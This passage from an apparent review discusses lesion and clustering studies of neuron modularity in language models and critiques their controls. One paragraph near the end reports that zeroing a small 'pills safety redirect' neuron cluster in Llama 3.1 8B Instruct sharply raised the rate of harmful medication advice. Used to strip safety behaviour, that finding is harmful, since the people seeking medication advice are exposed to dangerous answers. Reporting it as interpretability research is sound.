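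Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran into the same problem when they tried to turn a general model into a small, specialized one by deleting the parts not needed for its specialty. They estimated how much each part of Llama-3.2-1B contributed to predicting Python code and deleted the parts that contributed least. This made the model's predictions much worse, but a little further training on Python restored them.

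As a control, Michaud and colleagues deleted random parts instead. After a moderate amount of further training, the two versions were equally good at Python. They conclude that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that their method can identify. This result has the same limitation, because it depends on retraining. They also didn't test the pruned models on anything other than Python.

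Michaud and colleagues' toy experiment gives better evidence that two skills can share neurons. The input has 6 switches and 18 data bits, three for each switch. The network must compute whether the number of ones among the active switches' data bits is odd or even. They trained networks on each switch separately and on two combined tasks, one with the first three switches on and the other with the last three on. The combined tasks share no data bits, so a network could use separate neurons for them.

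The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least for the first combined task, as many as they could while still being able to restore accuracy on that task with brief retraining. In many networks, they could then also partly restore performance on the second task, so the remaining neurons still held some of what it required. The overlap varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure permanently removed the ability to do the second task. Networks that learn the same tasks equally well can therefore differ in how localized a skill is.

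### Single neurons are more specialized than blocks

The clearest evidence of specialization by skill comes from much smaller units. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four abilities that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

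Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron had its activation from the other problem in the pair. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

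They then lesioned each task's neurons by actually swapping in the activations from the other problem, and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
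| Average of all task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

As a control, the neurons of the other domains are lesioned. This is stricter in one respect than lesioning random neurons, because the control neurons are also important to the model. It rules out the possibility that the lesions simply damage whatever any difficult task needs. Results were similar whether the lesioned neurons were set to zero or to their mean activation.

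Han and colleagues also grouped the 46 tasks by how much their neurons overlapped. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found almost no match. The studies differ in their models, their tasks and how they decided which skills belong together, among other things, but the size of the units they examined probably explains part of the gap. If neurons for arithmetic and neurons for social reasoning lie side by side in the same matrix, pruning whole matrices to different degrees will reveal little of that division. Li and Subramani found a similar difference between circuits of single neurons and circuits with whole MLP blocks.

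However, Han and colleagues selected these neurons for their importance to a known task, as Dobs and colleagues did with their face channels. The experiment does not show whether clustering would find such groups.

### Clusters without a lesion test

In *Modularity in Transformers*, an early study of that question, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) examined how well clusters line up with neurons that seem to serve a particular kind of text. They studied an image classifier and the language model Mistral 7B. They divided each MLP layer of Mistral into 128 equal-sized clusters by grouping neurons with similar incoming weights. Separately, they selected neurons by comparing their average activity on one kind of text, such as biology, with their activity on a broad collection of text.

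If the clusters matched kinds of text, the selected neurons would be concentrated in a few clusters. The researchers measured this with a score that is 0.5 if the selected neurons are spread evenly across clusters and approaches 1 if they are all in one cluster. Random selection scores above 0.5 because some clusters will contain more of the selected neurons by luck. With 3.4% of Mistral's neurons selected, each cluster would contain about four of them on average, and random selection would score about 0.64.

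A control is therefore necessary, and Pochinkov and colleagues used a copy of the model with random, untrained weights. The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained model than in this copy, especially in Mistral's early and late layers. In the middle layers, the clusters matched the kind of text less closely.

The researchers lesioned the selected neurons, not the clusters. They removed enough neurons to lower next-token accuracy on the chosen text by about 20%. The damage often spread to related text, for example from biomedical papers to exam questions on medicine. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of its normal level, a much larger drop than on the philosophy papers themselves. A group of neurons whose activity looks specialized for one kind of text can evidently matter more for another.

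Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, cluster neurons and text samples at the same time to pair each group of neurons with the samples that activate it most. They first put every neuron's activity on the same scale so that neurons with large activations don't dominate. Their algorithm then moves one neuron at a time to the group where it most improves a score, does the same for the samples, and repeats until nothing moves. The score is the average activation of neurons on the samples in their own group, multiplied by a term that is higher when the groups are similar in size.

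They applied this to three Qwen2.5 models with 8,400 samples from seven categories, including mathematics, coding, translation and writing, and checked the groups in three ways:

- **Activation.** Each group of neurons was most active on its own samples. The algorithm maximizes exactly this, so the result is not independent evidence.
- **Prediction.** A simple classifier received only the average activity of each group and had to name the sample's category. With 15 groups in the largest model, it was right 82.4% of the time on new samples, where guessing would give about 14%.
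- **Description.** A language model read the samples that excited each group most and gave the group a label, such as "Algorithmic Programming". When the researchers asked for 20 groups instead of 10, a general writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing.

In the prediction test, Yu and colleagues compared their method with five other clustering methods, the best of which reached 79.1% in the same setting. They did not compare their groups with random groups of neurons, which might also do fairly well. Different kinds of text excite different neurons, so the averages of 15 random groups would also carry some information about the category. The small gap between clustering methods suggests that the exact grouping may not matter much.

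Even a perfect score would not show that the model uses a "mathematics" group to do mathematics. Some labels also describe the form of a prompt, such as a short question or text in a language other than English, rather than a skill. A natural next step would be to lesion each group and test all seven categories, since the researchers already have the groups and labelled samples.

### Clusters behind a particular kind of answer

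In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) lesion the clusters of neurons they find. ADAG is an automated system that traces how a language model reached an answer, groups the neurons involved, and describes each group in words. One test case is a set of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

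For each question, ADAG estimates how much every MLP neuron contributed to the five leading answers and discards neurons whose contribution is below a small threshold. For each remaining neuron, it then records which words in the question drove the neuron and how much the neuron raised or lowered each possible answer.

Two neurons count as similar only if they are similar on both records. ADAG calculates their cosine similarity for each record, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. ADAG averages this score over the questions in which both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to form 64 clusters for the whole set of questions.

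ADAG's clustering method takes account of signs, unlike the methods used on image classifiers. Almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 22.5% of pairs when the researchers used a more standard form of spectral clustering on the same records.

Arora and colleagues then set all the neurons in one cluster to zero and looked at the next token. The intact model answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. They list 25 lesions for this question, and 22 of them left "Austin" at 94% or more. Two had large effects:

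- Removing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%.
- Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Many of the lesions had weak effects, but the clusters involved may still be specialized. Several clusters concern other states, such as Hawaii and Iowa, so lesioning them should not affect the answer to a question about Dallas. A weak effect can also mean that later layers compensated for the lesion.

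Results for two more questions, whose correct answers are Sacramento and Atlanta, help show which clusters have a consistent role. The table gives the model's top answer after each lesion.

| Cluster set to zero | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
| "Capital city initiation" | Austin, 87.9% | Sacramento, 93.8% | Georgia, 80.9% |
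| "State name bias" | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |

Without the first cluster, the model names the state instead of its capital in all three cases, which is much better evidence of a function than a single wrong answer. The evidence is weaker for the third question, because the intact model already seems to get it wrong. Most of the lesions leave "Georgia" in first place and "Atlanta" with a probability of about a third. Removing the "state name bias" cluster corrects the answer, but it also lowers the probability of "Sacramento".

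The researchers report no lesions of random groups of neurons for these questions. This control matters because ADAG's clusters have several advantages over clusters of a whole network. Every neuron in them contributes to answers about capitals, whereas most neurons in a whole-network cluster may have nothing to do with the task being tested. ADAG also groups neurons by their effects on the same answers that are later used to measure the lesion's effect. And because the test includes only questions about capitals, it can't show whether a cluster also does other jobs.

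A fair control would remove the same number of neurons as the cluster contains, chosen at random from those ADAG kept for the question. If removing these random groups rarely changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", the grouping would explain the effect. Forming the clusters from questions about some states and lesioning them on questions about others would also help.

The same researchers applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Setting one cluster of 13 neurons to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, which fits the cluster's label, "pills safety redirect". But the lesion also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so it did some general damage. Again, the researchers did not compare the effect with that of lesioning random groups of neurons.

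### Communities from ten million prompts

The most direct test of clusters in a language model avoids several of these problems. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) formed clusters from 10 million varied prompts and tested them on another 10 million, without needing to specify any tasks in advance.

For each prompt, the researchers found the five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to influence the predicted token most. They then built a graph, connecting two neurons if they appeared together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To find communities in the graph, they ran the Leiden algorithm, which is related to Louvain, at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

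They measure damage with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p of all possible next tokens before a lesion with their probabilities q afterwards:

D = Σ p ln(p / q).

If the model was certain of one token and a lesion halves that token's probability, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. To count as explaining a prompt within a chosen set of layers, a community must pass three tests:

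- Removing the community's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing almost all the MLP neurons in those layers also gives at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.
- Keeping the community and removing almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers gives at most 0.2.

The tests that remove other neurons spare a few "always on" ones, which influence more than a fifth of all prompts.

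One community helps the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". They picked these prompts without checking whether the community had passed the tests on them.

| Lesion in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four that are always on | 3.15 |
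| Keep only the six neurons and the four that are always on | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers are nearly enough to preserve the prediction. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with almost everything else in those layers. Perhaps the remaining neurons make the model favor the wrong words when those six are missing.

Removing six random neurons as a control left most predictions almost unchanged. This is a weak control because six neurons picked at random from tens of thousands usually have little influence on any given prompt. A stricter control would remove six other neurons that are also influential after "an". The third test is stronger evidence, since keeping only a few arbitrary neurons would not normally preserve a prediction.

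The neurons also act as partial backups for one another. Removing any one does almost no damage, but removing several together does a lot.

Other communities have similarly narrow functions. Without one group of nine neurons, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is" instead of "are". Removing 42 neurons that support multiplication changes the model's answer for the missing factor in 799 = 17 × ? from 47 to 43. Many communities only promote a common phrase or suppress a single token. These functions are much narrower than the domains that Han and colleagues studied, and a test that measured only accuracy on broad skills would probably miss most of them.

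The communities explain only part of what the model does. For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% with a minimum of four layers and 3.3% with a minimum of twelve. Even for those prompts, a community explains the contribution of certain MLP layers, not the whole prediction. These are percentages of prompts, so they don't give the share of communities that have a function.
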